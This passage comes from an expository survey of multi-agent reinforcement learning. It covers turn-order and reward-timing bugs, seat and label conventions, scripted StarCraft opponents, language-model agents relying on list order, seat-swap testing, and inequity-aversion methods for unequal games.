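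The example shows that the fault exists, but not that trained policies exploit it. Terry and colleagues did not measure how much it changes returns. They examined the open-source version, not the original program that Hughes and colleagues used in 2018, so the fault does not by itself cast doubt on the original results. According to Terry and colleagues, the fault had gone unnoticed for years.

Researchers can look for these faults without training agents. They put the game in some state, choose an action for each position and run one step with a fixed random seed. Then they swap the labels and run the same step again. If the resulting states differ in anything except the labels, the order of processing matters.

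### Reward timing in Pursuit

The other case that Terry and colleagues describe concerns when the program assigns rewards. In Pursuit, eight agents chase 30 evaders that move at random. When pursuers surround an evader, each one that contributed receives 5, and a pursuer also receives 0.01 whenever it touches an evader. The program moved the pursuers first, then the evaders, and then checked for captures. An evader that had just been surrounded could therefore escape before the check, so the pursuers' reward depended partly on the evaders' random moves.

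Terry and colleagues removed this random part of the reward by swapping two lines of code. With Ape-X DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, the change raised total reward every time, by an average of 22.03% over four runs. With PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, the average rise was 16.12%, also over four runs.

Because the two versions base rewards on different moments, some of the 22% and 16% gains may come from captures that the old order failed to count rather than from better hunting. Scoring both sets of policies under the same rule would show how much of each gain comes from better learning. Either way, laboratories that used different versions could not safely compare their scores.

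### Making the turn order explicit

Terry and colleagues propose a different formal model, the Agent Environment Cycle (AEC) game, in which only one agent acts at a time. They treat the environment as an extra agent, number 0, with its own turns. A "next agent" function ν(s, i, a, j) gives the probability that agent j moves next after agent i takes action a in state s. Every action can produce a partial reward for every agent, and the full reward for an agent's action is the sum of the partial rewards the agent receives before its next turn.

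In the Cleanup example, agent 1 would observe the river, then fire. Agent 2 would then observe the river as agent 1 left it and decide whether firing was still worthwhile. In Pursuit, the programmer would have to attribute each reward to the pursuers' move or the evaders' move, and the random part would be easy to spot.

Terry and colleagues prove that the Agent Environment Cycle model can describe exactly the same games as the older partially observable stochastic game model. In their construction, N players choose their actions one after another without seeing each other's choices, and a final environment step applies all the actions together. One simultaneous step becomes N + 1 sequential steps with the same outcome. The newer model's practical advantage is that the programmer has to specify the order of events. PettingZoo, a large library of multi-agent environments, uses it for this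 reason and because it suits turn-based games such as chess.

Handling agents one at a time slows the program. It makes more function calls, which adds up with thousands of agents in a slow language such as Python, and it can no longer run all the agents' neural networks in parallel. An explicit order also isn't necessarily fair. If agent 1 always moves first, it still gets the contested apple. The face-down version avoids this only if the final environment step breaks ties fairly, which the Cleanup code did not do.

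### How a harmless label settles a conflict

A label can affect behaviour even if the rules give its holder no advantage. The biologist John Maynard Smith's Hawk-Dove game illustrates this. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2, and each can either fight for it (Hawk) or give way to a fighter (Dove). Two Hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury worth −4, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two Doves share the prize.

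| Own action | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

The game has the same incentives as Chicken. If the animals cannot tell themselves apart, the stable outcome is for each to play Hawk with some probability p. Hawk then earns −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p and Dove earns 1 − p. These are equal at p = 0.5, where each animal earns 0.5 on average and a quarter of the meetings end in a fight.

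If one animal arrives first in each contest and both follow the rule "the owner fights, the intruder yields", the owner gets 2 and the intruder gets 0. If each animal is the owner half the time, each averages 1, twice what it got before. Neither can gain by breaking the rule, because an owner that yielded would get 1 instead of 2 and an intruder that fought would get −1 instead of 0. Arriving first does not make the owner stronger. The opposite rule, in which the intruder fights and the owner yields, would be just as stable and give each animal the same average.

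Simulated games contain many labels that agents can use to form a convention, such as indices, colours and starting sides. Agents that learn such a convention can double their average return without learning anything about sharing or restraint, and the convention may fail with strangers who learned the opposite one. If agent 1 is the owner in every episode, it always gets 2 and agent 2 always gets 0. The average is still 1, so a plot of average returns would hide the unequal payoffs.

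Learning agents use arbitrary signals. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated a fishery with up to 64 agents, each of which could observe only its own past actions and rewards. When all the agents could also see a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, their combined earnings rose by 258% on average, and the fish stock survived in a 46% wider range of conditions. The numbers carried no information about the fish, but agents could use them to take turns or to leave periods without fishing. A designer might accidentally provide a similar signal by including a step counter in the observations.

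A fixed order for breaking ties can replace communication. In *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (2026), players share a reward but cannot see one another's actions. Each player keeps a table of the estimated value of every joint action, picks the one with the highest value, and breaks ties using the same ordering as the others. Since all players see the same states and rewards, their tables stay identical and they always choose the same joint action. The method would not work if they broke ties differently.

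### Policies that depend on position

Researchers often control all the agents with one neural network so that it learns from every agent's experience. Agents with identical observations then have identical action probabilities. They can take on different roles only if their observations differ, so researchers commonly give each agent its index as an input. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes experiments in which agents have no index.

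In one task, two identical simulated robots start at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one. Each has to reach the other end, and a robot can pull into either of two recesses in the middle. A pair with a shared network learned to use the robots' relative positions and velocities to decide which one gives way. This took about 300 rounds of training, while a pair with separate networks needed about 20.

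The researchers then added random noise to the observations. The shared network failed almost immediately, which is good evidence that it had relied on precise differences in position and velocity. The separate networks tolerated more noise and still completed the task about 20% of the time at high noise levels. Each robot could keep a permanent role in its own network, so the robots didn't have to work out each time who should give way. The separate networks' robustness to noise therefore doesn't show that they would still work if the robots swapped places.

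Another pair of robots had different masses, and the team's reward favoured a high top speed and low energy use. The best solution was for the light robot to move and the heavy one to stay still. Both robots began by pushing, and the shared network could tell them apart because the light one gained speed faster. Noise sometimes reversed the roles, so that the heavy robot moved. In another task, the robots differed in size but their observations did not reveal this, and only separate networks solved the task.

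### Opponents with fixed habits

Scripted opponents create another built-in advantage. In SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, they behave the same way every time, and part of this behavior involves the agents' starting position.

The enemy units are simpler than SMAC's difficulty settings suggest. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the benchmark, reports a test on three SMAC maps in which agents acted at random while the researchers varied the enemy's difficulty setting and kept the random seed fixed. The agents' rewards were identical across settings to at least the tenth decimal place. The researchers concluded that StarCraft's built-in AI probably gives the enemy units no orders. Their only order, set in the map file, is to advance towards a point, usually the agents' starting position, and attack what they meet.

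Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *SMAC-Hard* that enemy units that meet nobody on the way can reach the starting point and get stuck there. Agents learn to exploit this by hiding at first and then attacking the stranded units one by one. They report that many algorithms win this way on a map where the enemy has an extra unit. The tactic works because the enemy has stopped looking for the agents, although it may look like sophisticated teamwork.

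On another map, two marines face one zealot, an enemy that fights at close range. In the original script, the zealot turns towards whichever marine is attacking, so the marines learn to attack alternately and keep it running between them. This tactic requires coordination, but it depends on how the script chooses its targets. Deng and colleagues made a version called SMAC-HARD, in which the game selects at random from edited scripts. In this version, the zealot keeps targeting one marine, which has to keep retreating while the other attacks. None of the five algorithms trained on this version won a recorded battle.

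To measure how well tactics transfer, Deng and colleagues trained four algorithms against the default script for 10 million steps and then tested them against the edited scripts. QMIX had a win rate of zero on 12 of the 23 maps, MAPPO on 13, HAPPO on 16 and QPLEX on 19. These algorithms had won nearly every battle on most maps of the original benchmark.

A zero can also mean that the new opponents are too strong. To help check for this, the table compares these results, for QMIX on six maps, with those of agents that trained against the edited scripts from the start.

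| Map | Trained against edited scripts | Trained against default script, tested on edited scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Three marines a side | 99% | 1% |
| Eight marines a side | 96% | 4% |
| "MMM", with mixed units | 99% | 0% |
| Three stalkers against four zealots | 79% | 75% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 34% | 53% |
| Two marines against one zealot | 0% | 0% |

On the first three maps the edited opponents are clearly beatable, so the failure comes from what the agents learned against the default script. The two-marine map is uninformative because QMIX failed there even with direct training. The stalker maps are the exception. Stalkers can win by kiting (shooting, retreating out of reach and shooting again). Deng and colleagues argue that badly outnumbered agents have to learn to kite properly, and that kiting then works against other opponents. The QPLEX and MAPPO results fit this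 explanation, since their transferred win rates rose with the number of zealots, but HAPPO won 37% of battles against three zealots and none against four or five.

Mixing opponents during training makes the task harder. On a map with ten marines against eleven, QMIX and MAPPO won almost every battle whether the enemy always attacked the nearest marine or always attacked the weakest. When the enemy chose randomly between the two, their win rates after 2 million steps were 36.88% and 39.38%. Agents facing the mixture have to work out which enemy they have met, because a wounded marine should retreat from an enemy that attacks the nearest target but step forward as a decoy if the enemy attacks the weakest. *SLICR* (2026) adds trained opponents to SMAC-HARD and keeps the opponents used for testing separate from those used in training.

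### Language models and the order of a list

Agents can rely on an environment's accidental features without having trained in it. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed two copies of a language model in a simple game called DivvyBench. The agents had ten steps to take eight targets, and they chose simultaneously without communicating. An agent could take a "competitive" target only if its partner chose a different target, and a "cooperative" target only if its partner chose the same one. Both are coordination problems in the sense used here, because the agents wanted the same outcome in each case.

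Agents prompted with ReAct, a standard method that has the model reason before it acts, completed 96.7% of cooperative episodes. Yuan and colleagues then reversed the list of targets for one agent and told the agents that their lists might differ. ReAct's success rate fell to 0%. Both agents had been choosing the first target on the list, which was the same target only because their lists were identical.

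The researchers tested six existing prompting methods this way, along with their own, Theory of Scene (ToS), which asks each agent to infer from the scene how the team should divide the work.

| | Same order | One list reversed | One list shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, cooperative targets | 96.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Best of the six existing methods, cooperative targets | 96.7% | 4.7% | 20.0% |
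| ToS, cooperative targets | 100% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| ReAct, competitive targets | 40.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |

Reversing the list made the ReAct agents choose different targets, which helped when the targets were competitive and hurt when they were cooperative. A researcher who had tried only one arrangement could have concluded that the agents were very good or very bad at coordinating, depending on which arrangement they tried.

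ToS agents also used the shared order when their lists were identical, following it in 93.8% of their decisions. When the lists differed, they often sorted the targets by name, which gave them another shared order. They did this in 61.7% of decisions with a reversed list and 65.2% with a shuffled one. The experiment does not show how they would do if the names differed too.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the agents' labels. With no randomness in the model's output, ToS agents with identical descriptions completed 0.7% of competitive episodes. Naming them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Labels alone were not enough in another test, where agents named Leader and Follower were given a plain prompt and completed no competitive episodes, because the labels didn't indicate which targets each agent should take.

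Randomness helps identical agents choose different targets, but only to a limited extent. If two agents choose independently among eight targets using the same probability distribution, they pick different targets at most 7/8 of the time. With six, four and two targets left, the limits are 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2. The chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%, whatever model the agents use.

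### The seat-swap test

To separate the effect of a seat from the effect of a policy, researchers can run the same policies in both arrangements. Suppose policies A and B play a two-player game and have these average scores:

| | Seat 1 | Seat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | A scores 12 | B scores 8 |
| After the swap | B scores 11 | A scores 9 |

A averages 10.5 over both seats and B averages 9.5, so A's policy gives it a 1-point advantage. The average score is 11.5 in seat 1 and 8.5 in seat 2, so seat 1 gives a 3-point advantage. A had both advantages in the first arrangement, which alone would make its policy look 4 points better than B's. After the swap, B had the seat advantage and A lost by 2 points.

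This calculation assumes that seat 1 is worth the same to both policies. That is true here, because A gains 12 − 9 = 3 from sitting in seat 1 and B gains 11 − 8 = 3. A quick check is to compare the total scores, which are 20 in both arrangements. If the totals differ, the seat is worth more to one policy than to the other, and a single figure for its value is only an average.

The total can also fall after the swap because the policies were not trained in their new seats. An agent that has always started on the left may do badly on the right, even if the right is no worse a starting position. Training each policy in both seats before the test avoids this problem.

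Researchers also need enough episodes. Suppose the score gap between the seats has a standard deviation of 6 from one episode to the next. With n episodes in each arrangement, the standard error of each estimate is 6/√(2n). This is about 1.3 with ten episodes per arrangement, too large to establish that A's policy is better, and about 0.4 with a hundred. To support a claim about the algorithms that trained A and B, researchers also need several policies trained separately with each algorithm.

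In a shared-reward task, researchers can measure the effect of the swap by comparing the team's return before and after it. Five agents can be arranged in 120 ways. Rotating them through the seats takes only five arrangements and puts every policy in every seat once, but it mostly preserves who acts directly after whom. Testing a few random arrangements can show whether that matters.

A seat also combines an agent's index, starting position and place in the update order, which researchers may want to separate. They can swap the indices while keeping the starting positions, or swap the positions while keeping the update order. If only the index swap changes the scores, they should look for a fault in the code or for policies that read the index.

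### Comparing the remedies

Randomising the update order at every step stops one agent from always going first. In the Cleanup example, the agents would clean two tiles half the time and one tile the other half, whatever their labels. This removes the constant bias but makes the result of the same actions unpredictable. It also leaves starting positions unchanged, and agents still act on outdated observations. Resolving actions simultaneously is better where the rules allow it. SMAC-HARD, for example, processes the two sides' actions in parallel to reduce the effect of order.

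Randomising seats between episodes makes comparisons between policies fairer. In the seat-swap example, A and B would average 10.5 and 9.5, which correctly gives A a 1-point lead, but these averages would not show the 3-point difference between seats. Agents that can see their seat can still base a convention on it. In the Hawk-Dove game, assigning ownership at random shares out the benefits of the rule "the owner fights, the intruder yields" but leaves the rule in place.

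Reporting scores by seat lets readers measure the asymmetry, though it does not correct it. It takes almost no extra work when the researchers have already rotated the seats, and it is the only one of these remedies that would reveal a convention in which one seat always wins. A sensible default is to rotate seats during both training and testing, report results by seat, and randomise the update order only where the game cannot resolve actions together.

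Hiding the labels is more drastic and can make a task nearly impossible, as it did for the identical ToS agents with competitive targets. Real teams often have names, ranks and fixed positions, and using them to divide work is a legitimate way to coordinate. But if researchers claim that agents can work out a division of labour from one another's behaviour, they need to show that the agents still succeed without the labels and the shared order.

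## Handling unequal rewards and abilities

Rotating seats deals with unintended advantages, but some inequalities are part of the problem being modelled. A farmer at the top of an irrigation canal can take water before the farmers below, and some workers get more done in an hour than others. Most mixed-motive environments leave out such differences, giving every agent the same abilities and the same reward for each item. Researchers usually give the agents the same preferences too, which *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) compares to economists' practice of modelling a population as one representative person.

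Assuming that agents have the same abilities and rewards is a strong assumption, because it implies that any difference between their returns comes from what they do, apart from luck and seat effects. Under this assumption, an agent that earns more than another may well have taken something from it. Two popular methods of making agents cooperate rely on this inference, which fails when one agent earns more simply because its apples are worth more.

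### Experiments with people

Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had 54 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 40 rounds, each with the same partner throughout. They used two sets of payoffs:

| | Both cooperate (R) | Lone cooperator (S) | Lone defector (T) | Both defect (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High payoffs | 12 | 0 | 18 | 6 |
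| Low payoffs | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

Players cooperated 70% of the time when both had the low payoffs, 59% when both had the high payoffs, and 39% in mixed pairs, where one player had the low payoffs and the other had the high ones. Only one of the nine mixed pairs kept up mutual cooperation for more than 20 rounds, compared with 11 of the 18 equal pairs. The sample is small, and the difference in cooperation rates between mixed and equal pairs was only just significant on a one-sided test.

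In the mixed pairs, the low-payoff player was usually the one who ended a run of mutual cooperation, doing so alone nine times, compared with twice for the high-payoff player. Defecting can be a way to equalize earnings rather than exploit the partner. If the low-payoff player defects every fourth round and the partner always cooperates, both average 9 per round, although their joint earnings fall from 20 to 18. No pair managed this. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds and averaged 6 and 9, less than the 8 and 12 they would have earned from steady cooperation.

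Most of the earlier experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review also found less cooperation in unequal games, though one from 1964 found no significant difference between equal and unequal games when people played each other. In a 1999 experiment, cooperation was 77.5% in the equal game and 62.5% in the unequal one. In a 1974 experiment, full information about both players' payoffs raised cooperation in equal games and lowered it in unequal ones, which suggests that some of the drop comes from players comparing payoffs. *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2007) found that when players moved in turn, unequal pairs cooperated most if the disadvantaged player went first.

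Inequality can also help cooperation. *Social dilemmas among unequals*, by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, studies games in which each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Each contribution is multiplied by the contributor's productivity, and the total is divided equally. Suppose two players have productivities of 1.9 and 1.3. With equal endowments, the paper's formulas imply that full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 0.37. If the more productive player gets about 69% of the total endowment, a chance of 0.17 is enough, because the less productive player, who is more tempted to withhold, has less to contribute and so gains less by keeping it.

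Hauser and colleagues then ran the game online with about 40 pairs in each of five treatments. Pairs produced the largest surplus when the more productive player had the larger endowment, and cooperation broke down quickly when the less productive player had it. In the successful treatment, most richer players gave the same share of their endowment as their partner did, even when this meant giving three times as much. In the unsuccessful treatment, richer players often matched only the absolute amount. People can therefore judge a contribution relative to what the contributor has, but they don't always do so.

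Commons games add unequal access to the shared resource. In *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, villagers in Colombia and Thailand contributed to a shared water supply and then took from it in turn, upstream players first. Upstream players took more than an equal share but left enough to keep the downstream players contributing. When shares were very unequal in one round, contributions fell in the next. Janssen and Rollins (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, note that the groups that did best in such experiments were also more equal. The fall in contributions after unequal rounds suggests that inequality partly caused poor results, though groups that cooperate well may also find it easier to share equally.

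### When a dilemma is asymmetric

Demir and colleagues define an asymmetric sequential social dilemma by giving each agent its own payoffs Rᵢ, Sᵢ, Tᵢ and Pᵢ. The game is asymmetric if, in some state, at least one of these payoffs differs between two agents while the dilemma conditions still hold for both. The advantage need not always go to the same agent, since one may gain more from mutual cooperation while the other loses less from mutual defection.

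One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to any sentence they receive. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with the first prisoner's listed first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the second prisoner betrays the first, who stays loyal, the second serves five years and the first serves three. Anyone who judged the prisoners by their sentences would wrongly conclude that the first had betrayed the second.

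### Inequity aversion and social value orientation

Two methods make this kind of comparison during training. Inequity aversion is the economists' model that Hughes and colleagues adapted for Harvest and Cleanup. It replaces agent i's reward rᵢ with

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind others, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they liken to guilt. Agents collect apples at different steps, so the formula compares running totals instead of single rewards. Each total follows eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t), where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast old rewards fade.

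Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where groups of five settled into having two agents clean regularly, but every agent in the group had to have it. In Harvest, even one envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who overharvested, although the fines destroyed much of what the group gained. Hughes and colleagues warned that researchers must choose the mix of agents carefully in games with asymmetric outcomes.

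Social value orientation, which McKee and colleagues took from social psychology, gives each agent a target for how reward should be divided. The method turns the current division into an angle,

θᵢ = arctan(average eⱼ of the other agents / eᵢ),

and changes the reward to r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − w|θ* − θᵢ|, where θ* is the target angle and w is a weight. A target of 0° means that the agent wants all the reward for itself, 90° means that it wants the others to have everything, and 45° means that it wants to earn the same as the others' average. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, report that groups with mixed targets learn varied policies in several kinds of dilemma.

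### A worked example in Coins

One of Demir and colleagues' environments is a version of Coins with unequal rewards. A low-reward agent earns 0.5 for each coin and a high-reward agent earns 1.5. Taking a coin of the partner's colour costs the partner 1 if it is the low-reward agent and 3 if it is the high-reward agent. Suppose an episode supplies 20 coins of each colour, and the players split contested coins evenly, as in the earlier calculation. The returns are:

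| | Equal game, each agent | Unequal game, high-reward agent | Unequal game, low-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Defects against a cooperator (T) | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Cooperates with a defector (S) | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| Both defect (P) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now add inequity aversion, applied once to the whole episode's returns, with the same weight k for being behind and for being ahead.

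- **Equal game.** Two cooperators have no gap, so each keeps 20. A lone defector is ahead by 40 and ends up with 30 − 40k. Cooperating is better if k is above 0.25.
- **Unequal game, low-reward agent.** If both cooperate, it is behind by 20 and ends up with 10 − 20k. If it defects alone, it is ahead by 30 and gets 15 − 30k. Cooperating is better if k is above 0.5.
- **Unequal game, high-reward agent.** If both cooperate, it is ahead by 20 and gets 30 − 20k. If it defects alone, it is ahead by 50 and gets 45 − 50k. Cooperating is again better if k is above 0.5.

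Inequality doubles the weight needed to keep both agents cooperating, because each now incurs a penalty even when both cooperate fully. A larger weight doesn't really solve the problem. Above 0.5, the penalty leaves the low-reward agent with less than 0 from mutual cooperation, which is worse than the 0 it gets from mutual defection. If the formula penalised only being behind, the low-reward agent would always do better by defecting against a cooperator, since defecting would raise its return and remove the penalty.

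Social value orientation has the same fault. If the target angle is 45°, two cooperators in the equal game meet it. In the unequal game, the high-reward agent's angle is arctan(10/30), about 18°, and the low-reward agent's is arctan(30/10), about 72°. Both are about 27° off target, although neither has taken any of the other's coins.

### Four unequal games

Demir and colleagues built four unequal environments to study how learning agents behave, and used Schelling diagrams to check that each type of agent gets more reward from defecting than from cooperating.

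- **Coins with unequal rewards** has one high-reward and one low-reward agent, as in the example.
- **Coins with unequal spawning** has one standard agent and one "spawn-biased" agent. When the spawn-biased agent takes its partner's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.
- **Harvest with unequal rewards** has five agents that earn 0.5 for each apple and five that earn 1.5.
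- **Harvest with unequal beams** has five standard agents and five whose beam covers a wider area. In both Harvest variants, the beam takes agents out of play instead of fining them.

The baseline was independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns to estimate the value of its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The researchers trained it without a social term, with inequity aversion, and with social value orientation at 45°, ten times each. The table shows how each type of agent behaved.

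| | Q-learning alone | With inequity aversion | With social value orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Both take any coin; average return is about 0 | Some restraint, less from the high-reward agent | Little better than Q-learning alone |
| Coins, unequal spawning | Both take any coin; the spawn-biased agent earns less | More restraint | Less cooperative than the corrected version |
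| Harvest, unequal rewards | Overharvesting; low-reward agents fire more | Low-reward agents stop moving | Both types fire equally; high-reward agents spend more time out of play |
| Harvest, unequal beams | Frequent firing; wide-beam agents hit more | Better results, but a wider gap between the types | Types differ more than in the corrected version |

The worked example may explain why the high-reward agent was slower to show restraint in Coins. Demir and colleagues set the penalty for being behind at half the penalty for being ahead. At that ratio, the example's threshold for the "ahead" weight is 0.25 for the low-reward agent and 0.5 for the high-reward agent. These values can't be compared with the weights used in training, which apply to running totals at every step.

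In Harvest, the penalty for being behind had a weight of 3, sixty times the weight for being ahead, and an apple was worth only 0.5 to a low-reward agent. These agents fell behind however they behaved, and eventually stood still while the high-reward agents picked the remaining apples. The orchard then lasted well for the high-reward agents, so a sustainability measure taken from that group alone would have looked like a success.

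Under social value orientation, the low-reward agents appeared to target the high-reward ones. The social term gave them a reason to do so, because removing a high-reward agent narrows the gap in rewards. The evidence for targeting is indirect. Both types fired equally often and the high-reward agents were hit more, but they may have been easier to hit because of where they gathered apples. A count of who hit whom would show whether the low-reward agents aimed at the high-reward ones.

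The spawn-biased agent's extra ability was a handicap. Each time it took its partner's coin, it filled the grid with coins of its own colour, and its partner took many of them. A designer who had read only the rules could easily have expected the ability to help.

### Three corrections

Demir and colleagues changed both methods in three ways. They first replaced each agent's running total with its position in its own range:

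êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ),

where eᵢᵐⁱⁿ and eᵢᵐᵃˣ are the lowest and highest totals the agent has had so far. In the prisoners' game, mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both, and a betrayal scores 1 for the betrayer and 0 for the victim. In the Coins example, two cooperators both score 0.75, so they pay no penalty. The correction also helps social value orientation with negative rewards. An agent with 1 whose partner has −1 and an agent with −1 whose partner has 1 both have an angle of −45°, although the first may be exploiting its partner and the second may be its victim.

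Normalising puts a lone defector of either type in the Coins example ahead by exactly 1, even though the two types need different penalties to deter them. The low-reward agent gains 5 by defecting, so a penalty of just over 5 deters it, while the high-reward agent gains 15 and needs a penalty three times as large. Demir and colleagues therefore add a "social drive modifier" φᵢ, a separate weight for each type of agent that multiplies α and β, or w. They argue that agents with more influence over the environment should have a stronger reason to consider others. In this variant they used weights of 12 and 4 with inequity aversion and 6 and 2 with social value orientation, the same 3-to-1 ratio as in the example.

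The last change removes the original methods' requirement that every agent know every other agent's rewards at all times. In the corrected versions, an agent reads the normalised totals only of agents it can see. For the rest, it uses the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. This still requires agents to pass on honest reports, which can be guaranteed in a simulator but not among independently owned systems.

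With all three changes, both agents in the unequal-reward Coins game learned to collect only their own coins under inequity aversion, and they learned faster. In unequal-reward Harvest, the low-reward agents went back to picking apples, and under social value orientation the two types of agent spent similar amounts of time out of play. The gap between standard and wide-beam agents also closed.

### What the corrections leave open

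The researchers tested the three corrections only together, but some details of the games help to separate their effects. In Coins, every agent sees the whole grid, so local information changes nothing and the improvement must come from normalised rewards, separate weights or both. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types had similar reward ranges, so normalising affected both in much the same way. The separate weights or the local information probably did more to close the gap.

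The weights are a further reason for doubt, because with inequity aversion they ranged from 4 to 13.5, which increased the overall strength of the social term as well as dividing it differently between the types. Some increase makes sense because normalised totals never exceed 1, but the uncorrected methods had no multiplier. Demir and colleagues tuned those methods with a grid search and checked them in the equal games, but a weight that is sufficient there can be too small for unequal agents, as the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 illustrate. Social value orientation also did worse than inequity aversion in the equal version of Coins, so inequality cannot be the only reason it did badly in the unequal version.

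The researchers also chose the weights in advance, and the right choice isn't always obvious. In Coins with unequal spawning, the standard agent had a weight of 13.5 and the spawn-biased agent only 8, even though it had the extra power. This may be sensible because the power hurt its owner, but a designer would have to watch the agents play to know that. Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the weights instead.

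Normalising can also hide a real injustice. An agent's range comes from what it has experienced, so an agent that others have exploited from the start may never have had a high total reward, and a poor result then looks close to the best the agent can do. Results from two games and one learning algorithm are not enough to establish how often this happens.

### Whether to remove the inequality

A designer should remove inequalities that are accidents of the code, but should usually keep those that exist in the real problem. For example, if every farmer in an irrigation model reaches the water at the same time, the model leaves out the upstream farmers' power, which shaped the villagers' behaviour in the field experiments. Removing only one of several inequalities can also mislead. In Hauser and colleagues' game, cooperation was harder to sustain when players with unequal productivity had equal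 endowments than when the more productive player had a larger endowment.

Rotating roles between episodes is a compromise that makes every agent's long-run prospects equal. An agent that is upstream in one episode and downstream in the next has a reason for restraint that a permanent upstream agent lacks. Rotation therefore suits a comparison of algorithms better than a study of how unequal partners cooperate.

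Games that reward agents equally for cooperating also cannot show what a cooperative agent is aiming for. Shields (2022) explains that three motives would lead to the same behavior in these games: raising the group's total, helping whoever is worst off, and avoiding inequality. In the unequal Coins game, mutual cooperation is best for the worst-off agent, but mutual defection is the only outcome with no inequality. An agent that dislikes inequality strongly enough would choose mutual defection.

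A good design runs equal and unequal versions of the game with everything else unchanged, as Beckenkamp and colleagues did. The equal version shows what the agents can do without the inequality, and the difference between the two results shows the inequality's effect.

### Reporting results by role

Group averages are especially likely to mislead in unequal games. When both agents cooperate in the unequal Coins example, they earn 30 and 10, an average of 20. If the high-reward agent exploits its partner, they earn 45 and −5, and the average is still 20. Each stolen coin adds 1.5 to the high-reward agent's total and subtracts 1.5 from its partner's, counting both the penalty and the coin the partner would have collected. A researcher who plotted only the average could therefore miss the high-reward agent's switch from cooperating to exploiting. The dilemma conditions don't rule this out, because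 they never compare one agent's payoffs with the other's.

The equality measure described earlier would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, but it would not show which agent lost. It would also lower the cooperating pair's score for a difference that comes from the rules. Researchers can instead report each role's return as a percentage of what that role earns when everyone cooperates. Two cooperators then both score 100%, while in the exploiting pair the high-reward agent scores 150% and its partner −50%.

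Agents with equal abilities can also end up with unequal rewards. McKee and colleagues trained groups of agents in a version of Harvest, giving every agent a target of 90°. These groups' total return averaged 1,553, compared with 588 for selfish groups, but a small proportion of the agents received most of the reward. Agents in such a game learn their roles, so researchers need to report the spread of individual returns and examine what the agents with the lowest returns are doing.

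## Testing whether success requires agents to coordinate

A game can reward cooperation properly and treat every player position alike, yet still give high scores to agents that ignore one another. Researchers test whether a score depends on coordination by running an ablation. They remove an ability that coordination seems to need, such as seeing teammates or remembering what they did, and check whether the score falls.

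### Removing an ability before or after training

Researchers can test whether an environment requires an ability by training agents without it. Suppose a trained pair of cooks in Overcooked delivers ten soups per episode, and a second pair, trained without being able to see each other, also delivers ten. The kitchen evidently doesn't require cooks to see each other. The first pair may still rely on doing so, however, and if researchers remove that ability without further training, its deliveries might fall to two. This second test measures what the trained policies depend on rather than what the environment requires.

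If agents retrained without an ability still score well, a high score doesn't require that ability. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is required, because the algorithm may have failed to find a policy that scores well without it.

### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

If a game always starts in the same state and always responds to actions in the same way, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, so each agent only needs to know its index and the current time step. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, used this fact to test SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark. They trained agents that saw only their index and the time step, and compared them with agents that also received the usual observations.

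The researchers first trained time-only agents with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO whose critic (a network that estimates future reward) sees the full state during training. On the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved, they then tried QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. They ran each test three times.

| How the time-only agents did | Maps |
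|---|---|
| As well as sighted agents, with MAPPO | Two stalkers and three zealots a side; three stalkers and five zealots a side; the same with a colossus added; "bane vs bane" |
| High win rates, but well below sighted agents, with MAPPO | Eight marines against nine; 27 marines against 30 |
| Good results with QMIX | Two colossi against 64 zerglings; "MMM2", with mixed units |
| No good policy with either algorithm | Five marines against six; six hydralisks against eight zealots; three stalkers and five zealots against three and six; "corridor", with six zealots against 24 zerglings |

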